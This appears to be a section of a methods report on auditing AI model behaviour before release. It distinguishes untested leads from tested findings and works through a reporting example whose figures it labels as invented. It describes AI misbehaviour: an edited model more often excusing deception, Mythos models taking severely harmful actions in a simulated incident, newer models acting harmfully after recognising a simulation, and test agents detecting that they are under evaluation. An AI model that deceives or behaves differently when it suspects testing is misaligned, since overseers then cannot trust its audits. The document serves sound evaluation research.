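Whether a theme is a lead or a finding depends mainly on whether anyone has tested the theme itself. The three themes that Pope and colleagues reported for the edited Llama model would all be leads, because they tested only the hypotheses. Most of the published findings from Google DeepMind's diffing agents would also be leads, because the agents had no separate judge. Both projects were developing methods for finding leads, so this isn't a criticism of either.

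Five runs is a compromise, since a theme that appears in all five could still have a true rate of only about 55% (the lower limit of a one-sided 95% interval). Publishing every list matters more than the exact number of runs, because readers can then see how the wording changed between runs and which themes appeared in only some of them.

A report has to include the claims that failed testing, because one success in 20 tests is much weaker evidence than one success in a single test, and readers can't tell the two apart if they see only the successes.

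For a release decision, the auditor also has to set the threshold beforehand. Mowshowitz (2026) makes this point in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* about Anthropic's tests of biological risk. The scores keep rising with each model, each time the company judges that they are still too low to matter, and Mowshowitz asks what score would have been high enough. An auditor could write down before the analysis that a rise of more than two percentage points in the share of answers endorsing deception will delay the release. If the rise is then three points, nobody can call it acceptable without admitting that they have changed the rule.

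A theme's grade limits what the theme can support, but a low-graded theme can still be worth investigating. A developer can reasonably postpone a release because of an untested theme about deception, since a short delay usually does less harm than releasing a dangerous model. Releasing a model because of an untested theme such as "rejects deception more consistently" is much riskier. Reassuring themes should therefore meet the highest grade before anyone relies on them, while alarming ones can justify more testing straight away.

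### Rewriting a vague sentence

According to the ethical drift theme, the edited Llama model more often endorses maximising utility and dominance, and is more willing to justify harm or deception. This wording suggests an established fact about the model's values. The published evidence supports a lead, which might read:

> One untested lead is that the edited model may endorse dominance, harm or deception more often than the original. GPT-5 based this pattern on 14 hypotheses from one of three runs, 13 of them about answers to statements on personality and values. Two of the hypotheses had AUCs of 0.595 and 0.584, and the second did no better than chance on other categories of statement. Five of the 14 also support a separate pattern about questionnaires, so printed survey items may explain part of the result. Nobody has counted the answers that show the pattern.

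Suppose an auditor then tests the theme, after splitting it into three claims. With invented results, the reported finding could read:

> The edited model excused deception in 70 of 1,000 new answers to prompts about values, and the original model in 40 of 1,000, a difference of 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 5). Excluding answers that contain rating scales, the counts were 66 and 39. Two people labelled 300 random answers without knowing which model wrote them. One found 17 that excused deception, the other found 16, and they agreed on 13 (kappa 0.78). The claim appeared in four of five runs. Separate claims about harm and dominance failed their tests. On 1,000 prompts from real users, the edited model excused deception in 3 answers and the original in 2, too few to show whether the models differ.

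The second version is narrower than the original sentence but much more useful. It identifies which part of "ethical drift" held up and the kind of prompt on which it appeared. It also shows that survey items explain little of the difference, and it includes the numbers so that readers can disagree with the conclusion. A reader might consider a rise from 4% to 7% trivial for a chatbot but unacceptable for an agent that handles money.

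An executive summary doesn't need the full paragraph. A shorter claim such as "On prompts about values, it excused deception in 7% of answers, up from 4%" is still accurate, provided that the details are easy to find. If there is only room for "ethical drift", it would be better to leave the theme out.

Before the finding could count as evidence for a release decision, the auditor would have to collect far more prompts from real use, since five cases in 2,000 answers give very little information about ordinary users. Someone outside the company would also have to relabel the answers, and another team would have to check whether it found the same change without knowing what to look for.

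### Objections

When the answers are short, the main expense in repeating and checking a summary is people's time. At the prices Pope and colleagues report, five full runs of 200 hypotheses would cost about $90, excluding the cost of generating the outputs. Judging the claims on new answers would cost less than a dollar. If two people each spend a minute on each of 300 answers, they need ten hours in total. A company about to release a major model could afford this, though perhaps not a student who has found something odd.

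Auditors can't realistically label 300 long agent transcripts by hand. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents, for example, each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading only the messages around a relevant moment, such as the five turns before and after it. This makes the work manageable, but auditors should disclose it, because the evidence that explains an action may come hours earlier. If checking a finding still takes too much work, the auditor can publish the theme as a lead.

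Confidentiality limits the disclosure of some records much more than others. Anthropic withholds some information because it could help malicious actors or because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The first reason clearly covers a prompt that reliably produces instructions for a weapon. A competitor would learn very little from the number of claims that failed, the agreement between coders or the results of repeat runs, so a developer should need a specific reason to withhold them.

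Even harmless prompts are harder to disclose. If a developer publishes its whole prompt bank, later models may be trained on it and could then do well on those prompts without behaving better elsewhere. The developer could publish half the prompts, keep the rest in a private file, and publish a hash of that file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it almost certainly changes if the file does. An outside reviewer could later check the private file against the hash to confirm that the developer had not replaced the prompts after seeing the results.

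Releasing the raw outputs can reveal problems that the original team missed. Dubois and colleagues give the example of AgentHarm, which tests whether AI agents carry out harmful requests. Researchers discovered only later that some of its error messages had shown the agents a file path containing the word "benchmark", which gave away that they were being tested. Someone reading the logs could notice this, but it would not show up in a count or agreement score.

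A checklist can encourage people to fill it in without thinking. An auditor could report a kappa of 0.9 for a code that has little to do with the theme, or run the analysis five times at a temperature of zero and present five identical lists as evidence of reproducibility. Requiring the records of the checks helps more than requiring a statement that they took place. An outside reviewer could pick one theme at random and ask for all the records behind it, from the final wording back to the outputs. The developer wouldn't know which theme the reviewer would pick, so it would have to keep good records for all of them. This still depends on the reviewer being willing to read the outputs and ask awkward questions.

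Developers may learn to satisfy the standard without becoming more informative. They could word claims so narrowly that none reaches significance, or choose prompts on which the new model behaves well. Letting outsiders choose some of the prompts and rewrite some of the claims would make this harder. It would also help to include a model with a planted change that the auditors don't know about.

The model may also improve more on the published tests than elsewhere. After the four incidents, Anthropic added tests to its pre-release audit that target the behaviours involved. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.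 It also measured biased reasoning on a separate evaluation held out from training, where the same two models had the lowest rates. Held-out tests give better evidence of a real change.

Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release testing gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. Meeting the disclosure standard would not have suggested this exercise to Anthropic or revealed the problem in its earlier audits, but a published list of the situations tested might have helped an outsider notice that the exercise was missing.
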